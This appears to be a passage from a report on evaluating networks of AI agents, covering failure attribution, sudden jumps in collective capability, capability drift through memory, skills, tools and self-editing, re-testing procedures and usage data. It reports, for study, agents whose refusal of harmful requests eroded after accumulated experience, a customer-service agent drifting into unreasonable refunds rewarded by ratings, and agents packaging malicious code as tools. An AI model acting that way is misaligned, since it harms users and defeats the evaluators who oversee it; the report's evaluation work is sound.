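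*Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that many of a small model's predictions for the long logs missed the failing step by more than 30 steps. A model's internal activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of a small Qwen model. The classifiers identified the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3%.

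Totals over many runs are more reliable than verdicts on single runs. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in the carefully designed system.

### Failure, ability and responsibility

That agent browses the web. It may make the most decisive errors because it does the hardest work, and without it the system couldn't browse. Failure attribution looks for the mistake that turned a possible success into a failure, whereas an evaluator of a dangerous network wants to know what made a success possible. Evaluators could use the same tracing methods on successful attacks, but the accuracy figures above come only from failures.

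An agent that contributes little to a network's capability can still ruin its results. Jiang and colleagues built a workflow in which several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent only merged and formatted their outputs. The final agent received very little credit, but the score fell sharply when the researchers corrupted its instructions. In a dangerous network, such an agent might be a good place to intervene, at least until another agent took over the formatting.

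Jiang and colleagues also warn that people may mistake contribution scores for definitive measures of responsibility. If an attack depends on one photograph, the photographer who was paid $20 to take it has a leave-one-out score of 1, even if they knew nothing about the attack. Two coding agents that could replace each other both score 0, but that doesn't excuse an owner who knowingly supplied one of them. To judge responsibility, an investigator needs to know who understood what the network was doing, who could have stopped it, and who had a duty to do so.

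## Whether collective capability grows smoothly or jumps

How often an evaluator needs to test a growing network depends on how its capability grows. If capability rises gradually as the network gains agents and links, a test every few months will show it approaching a threshold. If capability can jump, the network could be far below the threshold in one test and far above it in the next.

An apparent jump can come from how the evaluator scores the task, from a new input such as a better orchestrator, or from a change in the state of the network itself.

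### Jumps that come from the score

The argument over whether scoring methods create apparent jumps began with single models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that the share of exactly correct answers jumped while the probability models assigned to the correct text rose smoothly.

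A network's score can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, one mistake ruins the result. If the reliability of each step rises in equal amounts, from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, the chance of finishing the task rises from 1% to 4%, 12%, 36% and 100%.

Using a continuous score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous scores and still found that performance began to improve only when a model's training error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that had learned addition from different random starting points. Their results formed two separate clusters, even on a continuous score. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that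 some real discontinuities could exist.

The definition of a jump also matters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes a test under which scores count as a jump only if their full range is at least 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fail that test, with a ratio of 8.5.

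An evaluator can check for this kind of jump by rescoring the existing logs for partial progress. In a simulated 32-step attack, for example, the average number of completed steps may rise steadily long before any attempt succeeds. The threshold should still require complete success, because an attack that stops at step 31 does not achieve a takeover.

### Jumps that come from a new input

Suppose a network's success rate goes from 20% to 85% on the day someone installs a better orchestrator. An evaluator could not have predicted the jump from the network's earlier results, because the new orchestrator was not yet part of the network. The evaluator can confirm the cause by putting the old orchestrator back and checking whether the success rate returns to 20%. This test works best on a copy of the network restored to its earlier state, because the agents may have saved useful notes or scripts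 since the change.

### When separate groups join up

A network can also change a great deal just by gaining links. The simplest model is a random graph, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. If agents have fewer than one link each on average, a chain of links from any agent soon runs out, and the network consists of small separate groups. If they average more than one, some chains keep going, and a single "giant" group forms that contains a substantial share of all agents.

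An agent is outside the giant group only if none of its links leads there. In a large network, the giant group's share S therefore satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

Suppose a task needs five particular specialists, which are scattered at random through the network and can work together only if a chain of links connects them.

| Average links per agent | Agents in the giant group | Chance that it contains all five specialists |
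|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No giant group | Almost 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

In a network of 1,200 agents, the giant group would begin to form at about 600 links and would contain about 700 agents at 900 links. It grows quickly from nothing, but without a jump. The chance of connecting all five specialists also rises smoothly, but later.

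Real networks aren't random, and the arrangement of links can matter more than their number. If one orchestrator is linked to every other agent, the network averages about two links per agent, the same as in the fourth row, but all the agents are connected. The calculation also shows only which agents could reach one another, and a connected network may still be unable to do the task.

### When a stable state disappears

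A fold is a genuine jump. It happens when a network has more than one stable state and the state it is in disappears. Suppose agents can use an old method or a new one. In each round, every agent looks at three others chosen at random, and uses the new method if at least two of them used it in the previous round. A small share of agents, ρ, always use the new method. If x is the share of all agents using it now, the expected share in the next round is

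ρ + (1 − ρ)(3x² − 2x³)

The network settles where this equals x. If few agents use the new method at the start, the results are:

| Agents that always use the new method | Final share using it | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 11% | 22% | 28% |
| 12% | 100% | None |

If something pushes the share of agents using the new method above the tipping point, the method spreads to everyone. As ρ, the share of committed agents, rises, the low stable state and the tipping point move toward each other. They meet at 25% when ρ is one ninth (11.1%), and above that value neither exists. Raising ρ from 11% to 12% therefore takes the network from 22% using the new method to 100%.

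Even if ρ fell back to 5%, everyone would keep using the new method, because every agent would still see three others using it. The evaluator can use this persistence to distinguish a fold from the effect of a better orchestrator, which should end when the orchestrator is removed.

### Cascades among 1,000 agents

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found both smooth growth and jumps. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. A few agents first shared a political post. The others saw how many of their contacts had shared it and decided whether to do the same.

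The experiment tested four posts on three networks: two random graphs, with averages of two and five links per agent, and a network in which a few agents had very many contacts. On the sparser random graph, the final number of sharers grew smoothly with the initial number for three of the posts. For the fourth, which supported gun rights, it jumped to about 73% of agents once about 1.6% shared the post at the start. On the other two networks, the number of sharers jumped for all four posts. The sparser graph's average was well above the one link per agent needed for a giant connected group to form, so such a group isn't enough to cause a jump. The agents' responses also matter. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

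Baumann and Starnini then tried to predict the cascades from the responses of single agents. They asked the model about each combination of post, contacts and sharers 200 times and put the resulting probabilities into a standard theory of cascades. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points.

The predictions worked only because the researchers had measured how an agent's response depended on its number of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post if 2 of its 10 contacts had, but if 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When the researchers instead used an average response for each fraction of sharing contacts, regardless of how many contacts the agent had, most of the predicted cascades started too early, and the gun-rights jump on the sparse network was missed completely.

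The agents in this experiment had no memory and knew only the post and two numbers, so a close match was to be expected once the researchers had measured how the agents responded to those inputs. Agents with memories and tools would be much harder to characterize. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) points out that better predictions of individuals may not improve predictions of the group, because a simulated group responds to its own earlier errors.

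### A transition point calculated in advance

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) tried to calculate a fold before running any groups. In each group, 32 agents spent eight rounds discussing whether a claim was true, and each read messages from only some of the others. The theory allowed two stable outcomes, with most agents right or most agents wrong.

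Fukushima used 31,824 queries to measure how a single agent running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to different mixtures of messages. Based on these measurements, the wrong consensus should have disappeared once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources.

The prediction failed. Across 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time even when 75% of agents started out correct.

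The main reason was the wording of the claims. The model tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted, and most of the test claims were false. The wording affected agents' answers more for some claims than for others, and the prediction had used an average from a different set of claims. When Fukushima used the values for the test claims, the same equations reproduced the results. Rewriting the false claims as denials made the groups converge on the correct answer.

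The runs were also too short. Networks change slowly near a fold, so eight rounds would not have shown exactly where the wrong consensus disappeared, even if the wording had been right.

The method did much better with a second model, Qwen3 8B. Across eight claims, each tested under two conditions, it correctly predicted which stable outcomes existed in 15 of 16 cases. Its predicted tipping points, measured as the share of agents that had to start out correct, were off by an average of four percentage points. Fukushima collected the single-agent data before running the groups but finalized the calculations afterward, so this is weaker evidence than a fully preregistered prediction.

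These results suggest that an evaluator could sometimes calculate a tipping point by testing individual agents, which takes few resources. But the tests need to use the same wording and conditions as the network's real work, and an evaluator may not know these in advance.

### The effect of group size

Adding agents can also make coordination harder. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents chose between two options with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and could change its own. Most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew. Beyond a critical size, the expected time to reach agreement rose exponentially, so in practice the group never agreed.

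The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the largest tested, were still well within their limit. These models are old, and the critical size generally increased with a model's ability, so current models may well coordinate in much larger groups. The mathematics behind the result describes a continuous transition, in which the majority shrinks gradually as agents become less inclined to follow it.

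Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. Small groups could settle on either of two words. As the population grew, one word won more often, until it won every time the group agreed. The size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to choose the other. A pilot with a few agents can therefore wrongly predict what a larger group will do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established choice also changes with population size before leveling off.

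Sudden agreement among agents can come from a bias they already have rather than from interaction. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid where each could see four neighbors. In all three models tested, the agents' own bias toward one answer influenced them much more than their neighbors did. That bias caused a gradual shift that might have looked like a collective transition.

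### Performance as the number of agents grows

Nearly all of this evidence concerns agreement or spreading. A network can agree completely on a wrong answer, so agreement can jump without the network suddenly getting better at solving problems.

An early study of problem-solving found an S-shaped curve. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, arranged GPT-3.5 agents in networks of 1 to 64 positions. They also put an agent on every link to criticize the work, so the densest network had more than a thousand agents. Average quality rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off, roughly following a logistic curve:

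quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of positions, α sets where the curve is steep, β sets how steep it is, and γ and δ set the range of scores. The curve has a steep section but no jump, and most arrangements stopped improving at around a hundred agents.

In the same study, networks with about four positions scored between 28% and 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, depending on how the agents were connected. A curve based only on the number of agents would not show this difference.

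Later work has not confirmed a general law. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found no significant universal pattern in how performance changes with the number of agents. In their own experiments, which used one to four agents, the number of agents had no significant effect on its own. Performance rose linearly with the general ability of the underlying model. But four agents are too few to rule out a jump in a larger network.

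*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, and that the best number of agents depended on the task. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. The clearest sudden change on tasks is a loss of ability in individual agents. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks go sharply from reliable success to failure as they have to track more interdependent facts.

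Averaging across tasks could be hiding jumps in these studies. If a network suddenly becomes able to do one task at 10 agents, another at 15 and another at 22, its average score over many such tasks will rise smoothly. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate curve for each task, especially for the few dangerous ones that a threshold covers.

### A threshold in collective search

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of jumps in problem-solving. It studies agents that search for a hidden answer by testing partial guesses and sharing the results. Each surviving guess branches into several more detailed ones, so wrong guesses multiply unless the agents rule them out fast enough.

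Suppose each wrong guess branches into two every round, and a report from one contact eliminates 10% of an agent's wrong guesses. With d contacts, the number of wrong guesses changes each round by a factor of

2 × 0.9ᵈ

With six contacts the factor is 1.06, so wrong guesses slowly accumulate, but with seven it is 0.96 and they die out. One extra contact could therefore turn failure into success in a long search. In a short search, success would rise gradually around that point, because a small difference in the factor has little time to compound.

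The threshold exists only for some kinds of search. When agents are guessing a password, one wrong guess reveals nothing about the others, so communication only prevents duplicated work. If each step depends on the one before, extra contacts between agents can't reduce the number of steps. Communication helps most when the same component appears in many possible answers, because ruling it out once eliminates every answer that contains it.

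Zheng and colleagues tested groups of 40 agents on three searches of this last kind: an artificial puzzle, a software fault and a missing physical equation. Simple rule-based agents closely matched the theory, but agents running language models matched it only partly. When a program passed on all their results, the language-model agents needed 10 to 13 contacts to find the software fault, compared with a predicted 10.9. When they could choose what to report, agents running one model needed 29 contacts, largely because they often didn't report negative results.

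More reasoning didn't lower the number of contacts needed, and often raised it. Agents running GPT-6 Luna concentrated on the same promising guesses when they reasoned more, and the average number of different components they tested for the software fault fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Individual agents were still at least as likely to solve the task as they were with less reasoning. Better agents can therefore gain less from communicating, even if the group performs no worse.

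The experiment doesn't show how sharp the transition is. The researchers tested only five numbers of contacts (0, 8, 16, 24 and 39) and estimated the critical number by drawing lines between the results. They also defined that number by whether wrong guesses multiplied, which is related to solving the task but not the same.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with a harmless task on which a program can measure partial progress, such as finding a planted fault in a large piece of software. Researchers would keep the models, tools and total computation fixed and vary the number of contacts in steps of one around a value predicted in advance. They would record partial progress as well as complete successes, and run independent agents at the same budget for comparison.

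If capability jumps, runs near the transition should form two clusters, one close to success and one close to failure, with few in between. The change should also be sharper in larger networks. To test for a fold, the researchers would remove the agents' contacts one by one, let the agents keep their notes, and check whether the group loses the ability at the same point where it gained it. Since the notes alone could preserve the ability, they would repeat the test with the notes erased.

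Testing 12 different numbers of contacts at three network sizes, in both directions, with 100 runs per combination, would take 7,200 runs. At the earlier estimate of $168 per run, that would cost about $1.2 million. Testing small models on a simpler task would cost far less and could show whether such jumps happen at all, but not where they would happen in a more capable network.

### Early-warning signs

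Before some transitions, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers look for this slowdown as a warning of tipping points in ecosystems and the climate. As a stable state approaches a fold, the point where that state disappears, the forces that return the system to it weaken. The effects of random disturbances then last longer and add up, so measurements vary more and each one is more strongly correlated with the one before.

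In the example of the two methods, when 5% of agents always use the new method, about 32% of a small disturbance remains after one round. The share that remains rises to 75% when 10% of agents always use it, and to 93% at 11%, just before the jump. If the random disturbances stay the same size, the variance at 11% is about six times what it was at 5%.

An evaluator could test for slower recovery by briefly pausing a few agents in a copy of the network and timing how long the copy takes to return to its usual behavior. For cascades, the evaluator could measure g, the average number of further links that each newly active link activates. The total effect of a small change is 1/(1 − g) times the original change, which is twice the change at g = 0.5 and ten times at g = 0.9. If g is approaching 1, a small push could soon spread through much of the network.

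These signs depend on the network approaching the jump gradually. If someone installs an orchestrator that raises the share of committed agents from 5% to 12% overnight, the network skips the stage where recovery slows. There may also be no warning when chance causes the jump. With 10% of agents committed, the share using the new method normally stays near 17%, but a run of random choices could carry it past the tipping point at 33%. Recovery would not slow beforehand, because the stable state would not have changed. Such a run could easily happen in a network of 30 agents but would almost never happen in one of 1,000.

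Warning signs can also appear without a jump. Recovery slows near some continuous transitions too, and variance may rise just because users start sending harder tasks. Distinguishing such a rise from ordinary variation is a change detection problem. The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence of safety, so evaluators should retest a network whenever it gains a new orchestrator, a stronger model or many new links, even if its recent results look stable.

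## Capability that changes after deployment

A test measures what a network can do on the day of the test. A week later, its agents may have stored new notes, copied new skills, connected to new tools or rewritten their own instructions. These updates can change what the deployed network can do without any retraining of its models, which is called capability drift. Two copies of one agent can therefore differ in ability after a day of different work.

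### Stored memories

An agent's memory may hold raw records of past runs or lessons a model has drawn from them. When the agent starts a new task, a program adds either the most relevant entries or the whole memory to its prompt.

Good memories can raise agents' scores a lot. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave agents lessons from earlier runs, with links to the original records so that the agents could check the lessons. The average score on eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 to 90.2 out of 100. On unfamiliar crafting tasks in Minecraft, it rose from 56.3 to 81.3, which would be enough to cross a threshold of 70 without changing the model.

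Memories can also make an agent worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, showed it the correct solutions, and had it revise its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. It solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, so the repeated rewriting probably caused the decline.

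In another experiment, agents had full control of their own memories:

| Model | Without memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5's two-point rise could be due to chance. But an evaluator who tested the GLM agent only at the start and the end would have missed that its score doubled in between and then fell back. Anyone who saved the agent's memory when its score was highest could restore it later.

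When agents share a memory, one agent's mistake can reach all of them, and deleting it may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop in which a wrong rule leads an agent to act wrongly, the record of that run enters memory, and a model later draws the same wrong rule from it. They compared agents that stored their rules with agents that kept only the records and wrote temporary guidance for each task. Discarding the rules helped in all four comparisons, raising the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% in one and from 92.7% to 96.0% in another. This shows that stored rules can do harm, but the evidence for the loop is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

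Accumulated experience can also change an agent's propensities. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent, in a simulated customer service job, behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had become much less safe.

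### Skill libraries

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call, such as a program or a page of instructions. An early agent that used skills was Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft. It wrote its skills as code, verified them and stored them for later use, according to *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

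Skills now spread between agents as ordinary files. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 of them from public repositories. They then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks, sometimes with skills that people had written for those tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| Public skills that the agent had to search for | 38.4% |
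| The same search, with the task-specific skills added to the collection | 40.1% |
| Task-specific skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Task-specific skills, with the agent choosing which to open | 51.2% |
| Task-specific skills, with instructions to open them all | 55.4% |

Some of the task-specific skills nearly spelled out the solution, so a gain of 20 points is probably near the upper end of what skills can add. Even so, a few files produced that gain without any change to the model. Much of the gain disappeared when the agent had to find the right files. Two weaker models scored one or two points lower with public skills than with none, but those differences could be chance.

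The size of a skill library is a poor measure of its value. *SkillRet* (2026) cites a benchmark of 86 tasks on which skills curated by people helped, while skills that agents wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

Updating a shared skill library can change every agent overnight. In a six-day experiment in Ma, Yang and colleagues' *SkillClaw* (2026), agents worked for eight simulated users during the day. At night a model revised the shared skills, compared each revision with the old version on relevant tasks, and sent the successful revisions to every agent. Ma and colleagues argue that the skills in use can't get worse, because only improvements pass the nightly check. That seems too strong, since a revision that does better on one day's tasks could still do worse on tasks the check didn't cover.

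### New tools and connections

A new tool usually arrives as a description the agent can read and a connection or program it can call. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With 20 tools, the number of ordered chains of up to three different tools is

20 + 20 × 19 + 20 × 19 × 18 = 7,240

With 40 tools it is

40 + 40 × 39 + 40 × 39 × 38 = 60,880

Most of these chains are useless because most tools can't use each other's output. A currency converter, for example, can't process a photograph. If each tool's output could be used by only one in ten of the other tools, 20 tools would form about 126 workable chains and 40 would form about 789. The full count is an upper bound on how many chains of this kind an evaluator would have to search, but it doesn't measure capability, since one code interpreter could add more capability than 20 calendar tools.

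Adding one tool to the original 20 creates 1,181 new chains, all of which include the new tool. If nothing else has changed, the evaluator can test only those and skip the 7,240 that already existed.

Agents can also build tools and package them for reuse, so a flaw in a tool can spread wherever the tool is reused. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, followed by a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects, the most cautious of six models refused to turn the projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to check for safety beforehand raised that rate to 69.0%. These were 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

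### Rewritten prompts and code

Some agents edit their own prompts or the program that runs them. The next run loads the edited version, and any copy made from it includes the change. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code and can branch new versions from an archive of earlier ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from 20.0% to 50.0% on a set of software repair tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that another self-editing agent went from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds.

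More recent systems are harder to test. The agent in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also edit its own procedure for improving itself, so it may start to change faster or slower. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent like that could be a different system at the end of a test than it was at the start.

Groups can improve their instructions in the same way. In a study by He and colleagues, a model revised its group's prompt over four generations, using records that did not include the correct answers. In a test where no agent could read all the facts, the revised prompt reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for a prompt written from the rules alone.

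Optimizing how agents work together can weaken safety even if each step looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used an automated search to improve a workflow for programming tasks. The winning design made three separate attempts and chose among the results. It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3% for the original single attempt. The selection step sometimes picked a more detailed answer that was also more harmful.

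### Groups that retrain on their own work

He and colleagues also trained groups of four Qwen3.5-9B agents on their own outputs, using only the outputs that passed an automatic check. This changed the model's weights, so it counts as retraining rather than drift.

| Benchmark | Automatic check | Generations | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (planning how to stack blocks) | A simulator runs the plan | 4 | 61.3% | 95.0% |
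| HiddenBench (combining split facts) | The answer matches what the original model usually gives when it sees every fact | 5 | 50.9% | 88.6% |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | The game score | 6 | 0 out of 25 | 4.5 out of 25 |

Each new generation beat the one before it on new problems, but the biggest gains came early. On PlanBench, the first generation gained 29.5 percentage points and the fourth only 2.1. On Hanabi, the fifth generation's gain was little more than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The first and last scores for PlanBench and HiddenBench come from tasks that the researchers used to choose among candidate models, which probably makes the last scores too high. Part of the PlanBench gain may come from shorter reasoning, because fewer answers hit the length limit.

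Retraining is easier to track than drift because each generation is a separate set of weights, and the developer knows that tests of the previous one no longer apply. When drift comes from agents adding paragraphs to a shared file, there may be no clear point at which earlier tests stop applying.

### A procedure for re-testing

The evaluator starts by saving a copy of the whole configuration: model versions, prompts, code, memories, skills, tools, permissions, links between agents, and budgets. Tests should run on this copy. It must not write to the real network's memory, because the real network's agents could then remember the tasks.

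Each round of testing repeats the same secret tasks so that the scores are comparable. Some tasks should resemble the network's recent work, because an unrelated task may not call up the new memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which damage from memory appeared only when the researchers controlled how much past experience the agents could reuse in the tasks. The evaluator should also include some requests that a safe network would refuse.

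A fixed set of tasks can't show what a new tool makes possible, so every new tool needs new tasks, including some that combine it with older tools. The saved copy should attempt these tasks too, without the new tool. If it succeeds, the ability isn't new. It also helps to include some unused tasks in every round, because developers may gradually tune a network to a test they see repeatedly. For a similar reason, He et al. used fresh problems for each decision to release a new generation.

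As well as a new model, a new orchestrator or many new links, the following changes should trigger a new test immediately:

- a new tool, permission or outside connection
- an imported skill, or a revision to a shared one
- an edit to a prompt or to the code that runs the agents
- a merger of two groups' memories

Memories change too often for every entry to trigger a test, so the network also needs tests at regular intervals. Completed tasks are a better measure of these intervals than days, because a busy network can change more in an afternoon than a quiet one does in a month. If the evaluator tests every 250 tasks and a sudden change is equally likely at any point, the network will complete about 125 tasks on average between the change and the next test.

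Evaluators still have to run the tasks, because inspecting an agent's memory does not reliably reveal a fall in accuracy. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, examined 805 saved memories from 13 methods and found no statistic that reliably gave early warning of such a fall. On new runs of up to 5,000 tasks, their warning models raised false alarms in 56.9% of decisions about stable memories and detected only 18% of cases where success had already fallen to zero. Success fell to zero because the memory had outgrown the longest prompt the agent's model could accept, which counting tokens would have predicted.

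### Separating drift from chance and from a changed test

Scores can change even if the network hasn't. A website used in the test may have a new layout, or a company may have updated a model without changing its name. To separate these effects from drift, the evaluator reruns the saved copy alongside the current network.

Suppose the network scored 60% at launch and scores 70% now. If a copy saved at launch scores 66% today, six of the ten points probably come from changes outside the saved configuration, and the other four from drift.

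Those four points could still be chance. Lee and colleagues reran agents without memory on tasks they had solved in at least two of three attempts, and the agents failed 9.7% of the time. If a network fails 10 of 100 tasks that it used to solve, that alone is therefore not evidence of decline. It helps to count gains and losses separately. If the current network solves g tasks that the saved copy fails, and fails l tasks that the copy solves, the evaluator can calculate

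(g − l) / √(g + l)

A result above 2 or below −2 would be unusual if the two versions were equally good. With 200 tasks, 24 gains and 8 losses raise the score by eight percentage points and give a result of 2.8. With 48 gains and 32 losses, the score rises by the same amount, but the result is only 1.8. Repeated tests will eventually produce an unusual result by chance, so an alarm needs a stricter rule than a single comparison does.

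Sometimes nobody can run the saved copy because a company has withdrawn a model that the copy needs, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. As a precaution, the evaluator can keep a simple reference agent with a downloaded model, fixed tools and no memory, and test it in every round. If its score changes along with the network's, the test has probably changed. This comparison won't detect a change in a service that only the network uses.

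Once chance and the test environment are unlikely explanations for a gain in capability, the evaluator can look for its source by restoring one old part at a time, as with a replaced orchestrator. If the gain disappears when the old memory is restored, the new memory was necessary but may not have been enough by itself. For example, a stored procedure for using a database is useless until someone connects the database.

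## Economic and usage data as early signals

Outsiders can often see how much people use agents, which jobs they hand over and what they pay. Few customers keep paying for work that fails, so these records are some evidence of what agents can do. Outsiders can use this evidence even when they can't re-test a network, which requires a saved copy. Regulators and outside researchers usually don't have one, and when a network spans several companies, it may be impossible for anyone to save all of it.

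Economic and usage data are indirect evidence of what a network can do. A new ability affects sales or productivity only after someone discovers it and changes how they work, and other factors influence each step. But Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, in which case evaluators may need to track growth rates as well as thresholds. Usage data suit that purpose because they accumulate every day.

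The available indicators measure how much work agents do, how much people delegate to them, how wide a range of tasks they cover, or the output that results.

### Volume

Some of the most detailed figures on volume come from inside AI companies. According to the September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time was less than the human total. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August. The two ratios cover different kinds of staff and agents, so they don't show which company's agents do more. An hour of running time also isn't a fixed amount of work, because a slower model takes longer to do the same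 job.

Spending has the same problem. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day by October, at the prices customers pay, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI said part of the increase could come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

For the wider ecosystem, the best public record is probably x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource while requesting it. The server replies with a price, the buyer sends a signed authorization, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, where anyone can see it. Published counts of these payments differ in what they include. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted payments on three blockchains for the analytics company TRM Labs. Visa, working with the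 data company Artemis, left out payments that looked like tests or attempts to inflate volume. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covered only one blockchain, Base.

| Source | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Base only | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 5 cents |

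Even figures from the same supplier can be hard to reconcile. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* also uses Artemis data, but gives a peak of 4.85 million payments a month. Twelve months at that peak would total 58 million, about half of Visa's total, so the two figures must measure different things. CryptoSlate reports that the monthly value of payments fell 77% between November 2025 and May 2026, but the monthly number was down only about 40% from its December peak.

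Most of these payments probably don't come from agents. Ordinary scripts can also make x402 payments, and these leave the same record as payments by agents. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to estimate how much of that came from agents. The permissive test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Using these tests, Hodge attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million to agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use $150,000 worth of AI in about nine weeks.

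Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price. The number of payments is even less reliable. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone who benefits from a high count can inflate it almost for free, since the facilitator pays the transaction fees.

Payment data also miss most of the ways agents can work together. When an agent uses a card to book someone's flight, the payment looks much like any other online purchase. Agents with the same owner don't need to pay one another. Nothing the OpenAI agents exchanged on their message boards would appear in sales records.

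### Delegation

Measures of delegation track capability more closely, because people tend to give agents longer jobs after they have done well on shorter ones. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rates how much freedom Claude has to make decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A model assigns the ratings by answering set questions about anonymized transcripts, a method Anthropic (2026) described in January. Translation gets a low rating because the original text determines most of the choices, while building a website gets a high one.

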